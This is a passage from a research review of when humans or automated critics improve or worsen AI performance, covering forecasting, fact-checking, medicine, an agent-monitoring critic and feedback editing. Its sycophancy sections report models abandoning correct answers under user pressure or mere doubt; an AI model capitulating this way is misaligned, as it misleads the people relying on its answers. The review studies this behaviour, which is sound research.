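| 1.4 | 0.500 | 0.417 | 0.456 | 0.415 |

The weakest AI makes the person slightly worse, because the harm from double-counting outweighs the benefit of the little new evidence it adds. With the middle AI, the pair does better than either partner alone. The strongest AI does better without the person. In this example, the AI starts to help the person at a precision of 0.68 and should act alone above 1.10, so complementarity exists only between those values.

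As overlap increases, the range of precision in which the pair is best narrows from both ends. At 45% overlap, the range has no lower threshold and extends up to a precision of 1.55. At 85%, the pair is never best, and whichever of the person and the AI is more accurate should decide alone.

The table also shows that adding the person reduces the weakest AI's error by 0.258 and the middle one's by 0.038, but increases the strongest one's by 0.040. The weakest AI gains the most from human involvement, as the hypothesis predicts, even though the person would have done better to ignore that AI.

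A person who weighed the evidence perfectly would never make the result worse. But they would barely help the strongest AI, which already has about 94% of their evidence. Its error would fall only from 0.417 to 0.415. To help it much, the person needs evidence it can't obtain, such as the airline customer's private choice of cabin.

Under the framework, overlap should stay roughly constant as AI improves, as long as new models use the same kinds of evidence as old ones. Overlap could change if a model gets new kinds of evidence, such as a patient's records or video from a camera in the room.

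### Why different mistakes are valuable

The double-counting person in this model knows how accurate the AI is, but people often don't when they use a new AI model or face an unfamiliar task. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study a person who reasons perfectly but is unsure of the AI's accuracy. They ask when such a person can use the AI's estimate and be guaranteed to do at least as well as by ignoring it, and sometimes better.

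Whether there is a safe way to use the AI depends heavily on whether the person and the AI make the same errors. If their errors are negatively correlated, so that the AI tends to guess too low when the person guesses too high, a safe way always exists as long as the AI's estimates are at least somewhat informative. If they tend to err in the same direction, a safe way exists only when the AI is informative enough, and the person's own estimate noisy enough, to outweigh the errors they share.

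Averaging two estimates helps less when their errors are correlated. If the estimates are equally accurate, averaging them halves the squared error when their errors are uncorrelated, but reduces it by only 10% when the correlation is 0.8. If the errors are identical, averaging does not reduce the error at all.

When the AI is more accurate than the person, the person's mistakes must differ more from the AI's for their input to help. A weighted average of their estimates can be more accurate than the AI alone only if the correlation between their errors is lower than the AI's typical error divided by the person's.

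| AI's typical error, as a share of the person's | Correlation must be below | Fall in the AI's squared error if errors are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.0 | 50% |
| Half | 0.5 | 20% |
| One tenth | 0.1 | 1% |

So as AI improves, the requirement becomes stricter and the benefit of meeting it shrinks. The calculation assumes that neither partner's estimates are consistently too high or too low, and that the person contributes only an estimate, not private information.

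Byun and Wilder compared people's errors with GPT-5's on two sets of predictions. On ForecastBench, which asks about future events, the errors had a correlation of 0.96, and combining GPT-5's forecasts with people's did not change people's error. People's forecasts had first been rescaled to fit the outcomes, which made them harder to improve. On predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments, the correlation was 0.22, and adding GPT-5's predictions reduced the error by about 3%.

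When GPT-5 was prompted to reason against the consensus, its own squared error on the social science experiments rose by nearly a quarter, but the correlation between its errors and people's fell to −0.34. Combining its forecasts with people's then gave an error 6% lower than people's alone, the largest improvement in the study. No other prompt made the correlation negative on either set, so a negative correlation may be hard to achieve reliably.

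These gains are relative to the person, who was the better forecaster after rescaling, so they don't show that a person can improve a stronger AI. But the same mathematics applies when the AI is stronger. A mediocre adviser who notices things a strong model misses can help more than an excellent adviser who misses the same things.

### Predicting which ventures will succeed

The advantage of different mistakes also helps explain the results of a forecasting tournament. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) chose 30 technology projects on Kickstarter and had models and people predict which would raise the most money. Fundraising was still under way, so no model could have seen the results during training.

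Each model compared every pair of projects. A group of 346 managers collectively made the same comparisons, and three investors with MBA training each ranked all 30 projects on camera without technology. The next table shows how well each ranking matched the money raised, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than chance.

| Forecaster | Rank correlation with money raised |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 |
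| Best investor | 0.45 |
| Managers' combined ranking | 0.19 |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and the best investor | 0.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini | 0.77 |

Only the combination of a person and GPT-5 Mini beat Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, by a margin small enough to be chance.

Csaszar and colleagues gave both rankings equal weight, but other weights would probably not have made the pair more accurate than Gemini alone. If *c* is the correlation between the two rankings, an equal mixture should score about (0.74 + 0.45)/√(2 + 2*c*). This matches the observed 0.67 when *c* is about 0.58, the highest correlation the paper reports between an investor and a top model. At that correlation, the best possible weights would raise the pair's score only to about 0.74, the same as Gemini alone. If *c* had been 0.2, an equal mixture would have reached about 0.77. An investor who was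 no more accurate but disagreed with the model more often could therefore have improved the model's ranking.

With only 30 projects, all these figures are uncertain, and even the model's lead over the best investor was not quite significant at the usual 5% level. The results also depend on the measure. The managers ranked the projects poorly overall, but their top five raised 85% as much as the true top five, compared with 50% for the best investor's top five. The researchers also merged the rankings afterwards, and an investor who could question the model or point out a weakness it had missed might have contributed more.

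### Asking people only about the hard cases

When human and AI judgments are combined on every case, the weaker partner has many chances to spoil a right answer. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested a more selective arrangement, in which the AI decides the cases it is confident about and people decide the rest. They used 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers, each either accurate or inaccurate.

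The AI fact-checker searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times. Its answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of valid runs that gave that verdict. The human raters were recruited online and had no particular training in fact-checking.

| | All 1,918 sentences | 280 sentences with low AI confidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| Majority vote of human raters | 80.6% | 71.3% |
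| AI, with people deciding the 280 | 89.3% | 71.3% |

The raters were less accurate than the AI overall but more accurate on the low-confidence sentences they received, so they raised the system's accuracy by 1.6 points. If they had decided every sentence, accuracy would have fallen by 7.1 points. This fits the break-even rule for corrections, since the AI failed on 39.5% of the low-confidence sentences but only 12.3% of all sentences.

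The gain may be slightly inflated, because the researchers chose the confidence cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure the gain. It also depends on the AI being less confident when it is likely to be wrong, because a confident error would never have triggered a request for help.

#### When the person is the one being helped

Jain and colleagues then reversed the roles and had the AI advise the raters on the low-confidence sentences. They tried nine kinds of help, including different combinations of search results, quoted evidence, the AI's reasoning, its verdict and its confidence. Only search results with quoted evidence clearly improved the raters' individual accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%.

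Showing raters the AI's reasoning and verdict along with the evidence raised their accuracy to about 85% on the sentences the AI had judged correctly, compared with 71.3% without help. But it made them less accurate when the AI was wrong, and the two effects largely cancelled out. With evidence alone, raters improved when the AI was right and did no worse when it was wrong. In a larger follow-up, showing raters the evidence brought the whole system's accuracy to 91.3%.

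The benefit didn't last once the pool of raters had gained experience with the task. Their individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set, and showing them the evidence no longer made a detectable difference. Showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered their accuracy. Sending the low-confidence sentences to people still worked, and the system reached 90.3% accuracy without giving them any help.

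Here the AI advises people, which reverses the roles in the report's main question. The less skilled raters gained from the advice, while the more skilled ones gained nothing or did worse. The experienced raters still got about 17% of all sentences wrong, so a lack of room to improve can't fully explain this. They may have learned to find the useful evidence themselves, leaving little for the AI to add.

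However, the researchers did not randomly assign people to get more practice, so something else may have changed. For example, less able raters may have dropped out.

### Doctors and chess players

The debate over who should have the final say is most active in medicine. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay published in *JAMA* in August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue that AI alone may soon provide better care than doctors working with AI. They limit the claim to cognitive tasks such as diagnosis and choosing tests, and exclude radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) quotes their forecast that superior autonomous AI will probably be ready for some medical workflows, and maybe many, by 2030.

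The essay's most direct measurement comes from a test of diagnostic reasoning. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, compared with 76% for physicians using it, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a synopsis for clinicians. Merali found a similar result for professionals working with the strongest models.

Other figures in the essay compare AI with doctors, but not with doctors and AI working together. In 159 simulated consultations, for example, a Google system prescribed appropriate treatment in 90% of cases and primary care doctors in 37%. This is evidence that the AI was stronger on this task, but not that a doctor's supervision would have made it worse. For the claim about supervision, the essay relies partly on the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, so it does not independently confirm their result.

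Nearly all the medical data come from written cases and simulations, where the relevant facts are easier to obtain than from a real patient. Two of the four authors also have commercial interests in autonomous care. However, the models tested are now out of date, so current ones may well do better alone. The American Medical Association replied, according to Axios, that physicians have to be in the loop because health care is delivered to people. That is a view about what patients should have, so accuracy figures can't prove or disprove it. Average accuracy also doesn't reflect how serious each mistake is, and a doctor who lowers the average slightly could still be worth including if they prevent rare but disastrous errors.

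People often say that teams of a person and a computer were the strongest chess players until the person no longer improved the computer's play. That would fit the upper threshold in the Bayesian model, since today's best chess programs are far stronger than Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion in 1997.

Little recent research compares people using AI with AI alone. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, classified 84 groups of chess studies from 2023 to 2026 and found that only seven groups measured whether people and AI complement each other, none of them with language models. They also warn that a player's improvement with a program's help doesn't show that the pair is better than the program alone.

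## When guidance makes results worse or less predictable

People can lower a strong AI's performance because they often can't tell when it is right. Better judgment doesn't always prevent this. Vasudev and colleagues used an automated critic to monitor AI agents. The critic was very good at predicting which runs would fail, yet using it lowered one agent's performance by about 26 percentage points.

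The critic was a small language model, not a person. It had no private information about the task, and its warnings didn't identify the mistake. The experiment therefore tests the effect of interruptions more than the value of human knowledge.

### An accurate critic that did harm

Vasudev and colleagues trained the critic on 7,636 steps from earlier runs, each labeled by whether the run had succeeded. Given one step from a failed run and one from a successful run, the critic would rate the step from the failed run as riskier about 94% of the time. When the critic estimated the chance of failure at above 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning to reconsider. The critic could intervene up to three times per task.

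The researchers tested both kinds of intervention with and without an adjustment for overconfidence, which made four versions. The next table shows each model's success rate without the critic and how much that rate changed with the best of the four versions.

| | HotPotQA (questions that combine several facts) | GAIA (general assistant tasks) | ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
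| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0%, −2.3 | 18.9%, −4.4 | 5.8%, +2.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3%, 0.0 | 34.4%, −3.3 | 14.7%, +1.1 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0%, −26.0 | 46.7%, −30.0 | 16.1%, +0.5 |

The critic helped only on household tasks, which the agents almost always failed. Even Qwen's gain of 2.8 points (p = 0.014) is uncertain, because the experiment could reliably detect only changes of about four points.

The harm did not depend on model size. MiniMax-M2.1 lost by far the most, although it is much larger than Qwen-3-8B, the smallest of the three models. A high failure rate wasn't enough to make the critic useful either. Qwen failed 81% of the GAIA tasks and still did slightly worse with the critic, though with only 30 tasks, that loss could be chance.

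#### What the 50-task pilot predicted

Before the full household experiment, the researchers ran a pilot with Qwen on 50 tasks. The agent failed about 89% of the time without the critic. The critic repaired about 12% of those failures and spoiled about 56% of the successes. The break-even failure rate was therefore

0.56/(0.12 + 0.56) = 82%.

Since 89% is above 82%, the critic should help, and the expected gain is

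0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 = 0.045, or 4.5 points.

The critic thus spoiled more than half of the agent's successes and still helped, because there were so few of them.

The pilot correctly predicted the direction of the full result but not its size. Without the critic, the agent failed 94.2% of the time across all 202 tasks. At that failure rate, the pilot's figures imply a gain of about 8 points, but the four versions gained between 1.1 and 2.8. The pilot's disruption rate was imprecise because one run of 50 tasks contained only about five successes.

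#### Why the interruptions hurt

On HotPotQA, the critic only spoiled runs in which the agent would have succeeded within its first two steps. In one case, the agent already had the answer to which star of *Roseanne* was in *Scream 2*. The critic interrupted, so the agent started a search, but the critic interrupted that too, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. With MiniMax, the share of questions left unanswered rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

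The critic's accuracy made little difference to Qwen's results on these questions. Qwen succeeded 49% of the time when interrupted at random as often as the critic interrupted it, compared with 51% with the critic and 57% without interruptions. Waiting until after the fifth step to interrupt reduced the loss, bringing success to 53%, but the same restriction removed the gain on household tasks.

More detailed warnings did not reliably help. Replacing the standard warning with an explanation written by the agent's own model raised Qwen's success rate on HotPotQA from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below its 57.0% without the critic. The same change lowered MiniMax's success rate from 36.7% to 24.7%.

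Even a critic that interrupted only the runs that were going to fail would have added just 4.0 to 7.7 points on HotPotQA, while always choosing the better of two finished runs would have added 6.7 to 11.0. This suggests that someone who can recognize a good answer but can't explain how to fix a bad one would do better to let the agent run twice and pick the better result.

The paper's pooled counts for HotPotQA and GAIA don't fit MiniMax's losses of 26 and 30 points. In those counts, the critic repaired 61 of MiniMax's failures and spoiled 62 of its successes, which would leave the success rate almost unchanged. The success rates, which the paper reports for each run, are probably more reliable than the counts.

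### Human comments with uneven results

People can give an agent information that this critic lacked, but their comments don't help every model equally. In one comparison, three language models extracted details of datasets and tools from neuroscience papers, with and without a person commenting on their output. The next table gives the models' F1 scores, which combine the share of extracted items that were correct with the share of correct items that the model found.

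| Model | Without comments | With comments | Gain | Share of the gap to 100 closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.8 | 91.1 | 7.3 | 45% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 67.5 | 76.3 | 8.8 | 27% |
| GPT-4o mini | 65.2 | 68.7 | 3.5 | 10% |

The weakest model gained least on both measures. On a different task, finding scientific terms in a single article, comments raised the number of terms found from 30 to 50 for Claude and from 10 to 15 for DeepSeek, but lowered it from 11 to 9 for GPT-4o mini. On a third task, copying the structure of a questionnaire, comments made no difference to the results of Claude or GPT-4o mini.

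These results come from very few documents and have no retry baseline, so they are weak evidence about any of the models. They do fit the broader pattern that the weakest model often can't use the help.

### Giving in to mistaken objections

People also object to answers that are right. How much this hurts depends on how often they do so and on how often the model gives in. Apart from changes due to chance, the disruption rate is the product of the two:

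*d* = (share of right answers the person objects to) × (share of those the model abandons).

Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, measured the second factor for seven models on multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. When a model answered correctly, they showed it an argument for one of the wrong options and asked again. In the next table, a question counts as eligible if the model got it right and had also written an argument for a wrong answer when asked. The eligible share is therefore a rough guide to baseline strength.

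| Model | Eligible questions | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59% | 97.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 78% | 64.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 81% | 39.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 89% | 23.4% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 87% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 83% | 17.5% |

The weakest model abandoned its right answers under pressure almost every time, and within each family the larger models did so less often. Across families, neither size nor baseline strength reliably predicts how often a model does this. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.5-35B had similar shares of eligible questions, but Llama abandoned more than four times as many of its right answers.

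Suppose a person wrongly objects to 10% of a model's right answers. A weak model that gets 600 of 1,000 questions right and gives in as often as Llama-3.1-8B would lose about 58 right answers. A strong model that gets 900 right and gives in as often as Qwen3.5-35B would lose about 16. However, people may wrongly object more often to a strong model, because its right answers are harder for them to recognize. If they objected to 37% of its right answers, the strong model would also lose about 58.

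Real users would probably have less effect than this experiment suggests, because language models wrote the arguments specifically to support a wrong answer and the tested models had their reasoning modes turned off. Models gave in more often when told that they had written the argument themselves in an earlier session, by 7.1 points on average and by 18.7 for Qwen3.5-4B.

#### Objections without an argument

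Many real objections contain no argument. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) tested remarks that doubted an answer, cited an unnamed expert, expressed disappointment or appealed to what other people think. Two models with 1 to 2 billion weights abandoned 41.8% and 43.1% of their correct answers, but corrected only 12.5% and 14.0% of their wrong ones. At those rates, such objections do net harm unless the model initially gets at least three-quarters of the questions wrong.

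Aamir and Bin Adil repeated the test with eight models and several wordings of each remark. Before collecting the data, they predicted that objections would spoil more answers than they repaired at every model size, but this did not hold for the larger models. In the Llama family, the ratio of spoiled to repaired answers fell from 3.6 at 1 billion weights to 1.0 at 8 billion, and it fell similarly in the Qwen family.

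Strong models don't all resist pressure in the same way. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed about 760,000 exchanges with eleven frontier models, each with and without a single line of objection. Some lines stated the opposite conclusion, and others only challenged the answer. How the models ranked by how often they changed their answers under one kind of line was almost unrelated to how they ranked under the other. Models were also several times more likely to change an answer when they were close to undecided.

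A low rate of changed answers isn't necessarily good, because a model that ignores every objection keeps its wrong answers as well as its right ones. Huang and Zhang found that one model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any work. Counting changed answers alone wouldn't distinguish these two behaviors.

### Three meanings of variance

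Guidance can raise a model's average success rate and still make individual results less predictable. Variance measures this unpredictability. If we count a success as 1 and a failure as 0, and the chance of success is *g*, the variance of a single outcome is

*g*(1 − *g*)² + (1 − *g*)*g*² = *g*(1 − *g*).

The variance of a pass/fail result is zero when the model always succeeds or always fails, and highest when it succeeds half the time. Guidance that raises the success rate can therefore increase the variance for a weak model and reduce it for a strong one.

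| | Success without guidance | Success with guidance | Variance without | Variance with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 10% | 45% | 0.09 | 0.2475 |
| Strong model | 90% | 95% | 0.09 | 0.0475 |

Guidance makes the weak model's results much less predictable, but only because the model failed so consistently without it. This loss of predictability isn't a reason to avoid guidance. However, a user who can't check the results might still prefer a model that reliably fails, which they would know not to rely on, to one that succeeds unpredictably.

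The variance can come from three places:

- Between repeated runs, the same model gets different results on the same task with the same adviser.
- Between tasks, guidance works on some problems and not on others.
- Between advisers, some people help more than others.

Suppose the weak model's 45% success rate is an average over two equally common advisers, 70% with one and 20% with the other. The variance in outcomes is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 with the better adviser and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 with the worse one, which averages 0.185. The difference between advisers adds 0.25² = 0.0625, because each adviser's success rate is 25 points from the overall average. The total is 0.2475, so about a quarter of the variance comes from who gives the advice.

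The within-adviser variance of 0.185 includes differences between tasks and differences between runs of the same task. If the model always succeeds on the same 70 of 100 tasks with the better adviser, repeating a run changes nothing, and that adviser's variance of 0.21 comes entirely from differences between tasks. If the model instead has a 70% chance of success on every task, the variance comes entirely from differences between runs, and retrying a failed task will often work.

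Variation between advisers matters most when one person gives all the advice. If each of 100 tasks gets its own randomly chosen adviser, the standard deviation of the overall success rate is about 5 points. If one randomly chosen adviser helps with all 100, it is about 25 points, because testing more tasks doesn't average out that person's skill. Zhao and colleagues' experiment has this weakness because it had only one user.

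#### What researchers have measured

No study appears to have measured all three kinds of variance for models of different strengths, and certainly none has done so with people as advisers. Existing studies cover only parts of the question.

Vasudev and colleagues report that MiniMax scored between 43.3% and 50.0% on GAIA in three runs without the critic, but between 3.3% and 26.7% with one version of it. On HotPotQA, GLM's results varied less with one version of the critic (68% to 69%) than without it (66% to 74%). Three runs per condition are too few to reveal a pattern by model strength.

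A model's behavior can differ between setups even when the random choice of words is turned off. With it off, Aamir and Bin Adil changed only the numerical precision of the calculations, and their classification changed for about one exchange in ten, for example from keeping an answer to abandoning it.

Nikeghbal and colleagues used language models as advisers, showing each model arguments written by the others. Which model was challenged explained 76.7% of the variation in how often models gave in, and the source of the argument explained 12.0%. Cupiał and colleagues had found a similar imbalance for helpful advice. But people may differ from one another more than language models do, and neither result shows whether weak models are more sensitive to the choice of adviser. Testing this would require several people to advise every model on the same tasks more than once.

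### Editing the answer instead of commenting on it

When a person comments on an answer, the model usually rewrites the whole answer and can change parts that were right. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested an alternative in *In-Place Feedback*. The person corrects the faulty passage directly and deletes whatever depended on it. The model then continues writing from that point, without seeing its earlier mistake.

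In the controlled experiments, GPT-5 mini gave the feedback in place of a person on four of the five benchmarks. It had the correct answer, identified the first serious error and suggested a fix without revealing the answer. For direct editing, it also made the change in the text. The next table shows the results after four rounds on 126 graduate-level science questions, with gains calculated from the paper's scores.

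| Model | First answer | After comments | After direct edits | Gain from comments | Gain from edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 5.6% | 15.1% | 38.9% | 9.5 | 33.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.0% | 27.0% | 43.7% | 23.0 | 39.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.3% | 40.5% | 51.6% | 30.2 | 41.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 17.5% | 51.6% | 58.7% | 34.1 | 41.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.3% | 50.8% | 53.2% | 32.5 | 34.9 |

The two large models gained more from comments than the three small ones did, but both groups gained about the same from direct edits. Much of the small models' difficulty therefore seems to be in finding where a correction goes and applying it, which the editor did for them in the direct edits.

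Choi and colleagues attribute the smaller benefit for large models mainly to a lack of room to improve. That fits the results on competition mathematics, where Gemma-3-27B reached 91.0% with comments and 92.4% with edits. But on the science questions, both large models still failed about half the time after comments, so they had room to improve. The researchers' other explanation, that large models are better at following instructions, fits the science results better.

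Another test separated the effect of editing the answer from the effect of removing the earlier conversation. The researchers gave the model its edited answer in a new message but left the earlier conversation in place. After nine rounds on the science questions, Gemma-3-4B scored 27.0% with comments, 51.6% with this version and 53.2% with full direct editing, so almost all of its gain came from the edit itself. For Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics, the edited answer alone gave no benefit (85.8%, against 86.2% with comments), but also removing the earlier conversation raised the score to 92.8%.

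#### Does editing protect what was already right?

The scores above can't show whether models keep their correct answers after feedback, because a question counts as solved in every round after a model first solves it. Choi and colleagues tested this on logic puzzles, where they could check every cell of a grid after each round. A program identified up to four wrong cells and gave their correct values.

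The models solved more of these puzzles with direct editing than with comments. After nine rounds, the success rate was 90.6% with edits and 77.1% with comments for Gemma-3-4B, 92.2% and 69.0% for Qwen2.5-7B, and 79.0% and 65.2% for Llama-3.1-8B. Direct editing did better because the models applied more of the corrections in later rounds and fixed more errors that nobody had pointed out. The gain did not come from keeping more correct cells. With comments, the models kept more than 90% of their correct cells from one round to the next, and the two large models generally kept more of them than with edits.

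Edits did not protect correct cells better partly because a model often revisits the same cells as it reasons through a puzzle and can overwrite a correction. The automated editor was also unreliable. Another model judged only 53.9% of the editor's puzzle edits appropriate, and most of the rest left in reasoning that depended on the error. A careful human editor might do better.

The person giving feedback also has to know the fix. After nine rounds of direct editing, Qwen2.5-7B reached 23.0% on the science questions when the feedback only pointed out the error and 69.0% when it also suggested a fix. Comments without a fix led to an even lower score, 15.9%.

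#### The user study

Fifteen people who had each written at least one paper in English used Gemma-3-27B to summarize papers they knew well. They revised the summaries in three ways: by commenting, by editing directly, and by choosing freely between the two. They then rated each method from 1 to 10 on their satisfaction with the result and their fatigue. On the same scale, they rated how well the model had applied their corrections, kept the good parts, and improved parts they hadn't mentioned.

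Participants rated direct editing above commenting on all five questions, with the largest difference for fatigue. Some complained that when they commented, the model changed parts they had not mentioned and undid edits they had already accepted, so they had to reread the whole summary after each round. This conflicts with the puzzle results on preservation, perhaps because a summary has many acceptable wordings, so a model can rewrite it acceptably without keeping the wording the person liked.

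Participants rated the free choice between methods highest on every question. They often used comments to reorganize a summary and then edited the details themselves. They found comments more useful when they knew what they wanted but not how to word it.

The study used only one model and measured people's impressions rather than the accuracy of the summaries, so it can't show whether direct editing helps people more with a weak model than with a strong one. Choi and colleagues could not test the method on the strongest models because most commercial providers don't let users continue a model's answer from an edited passage.
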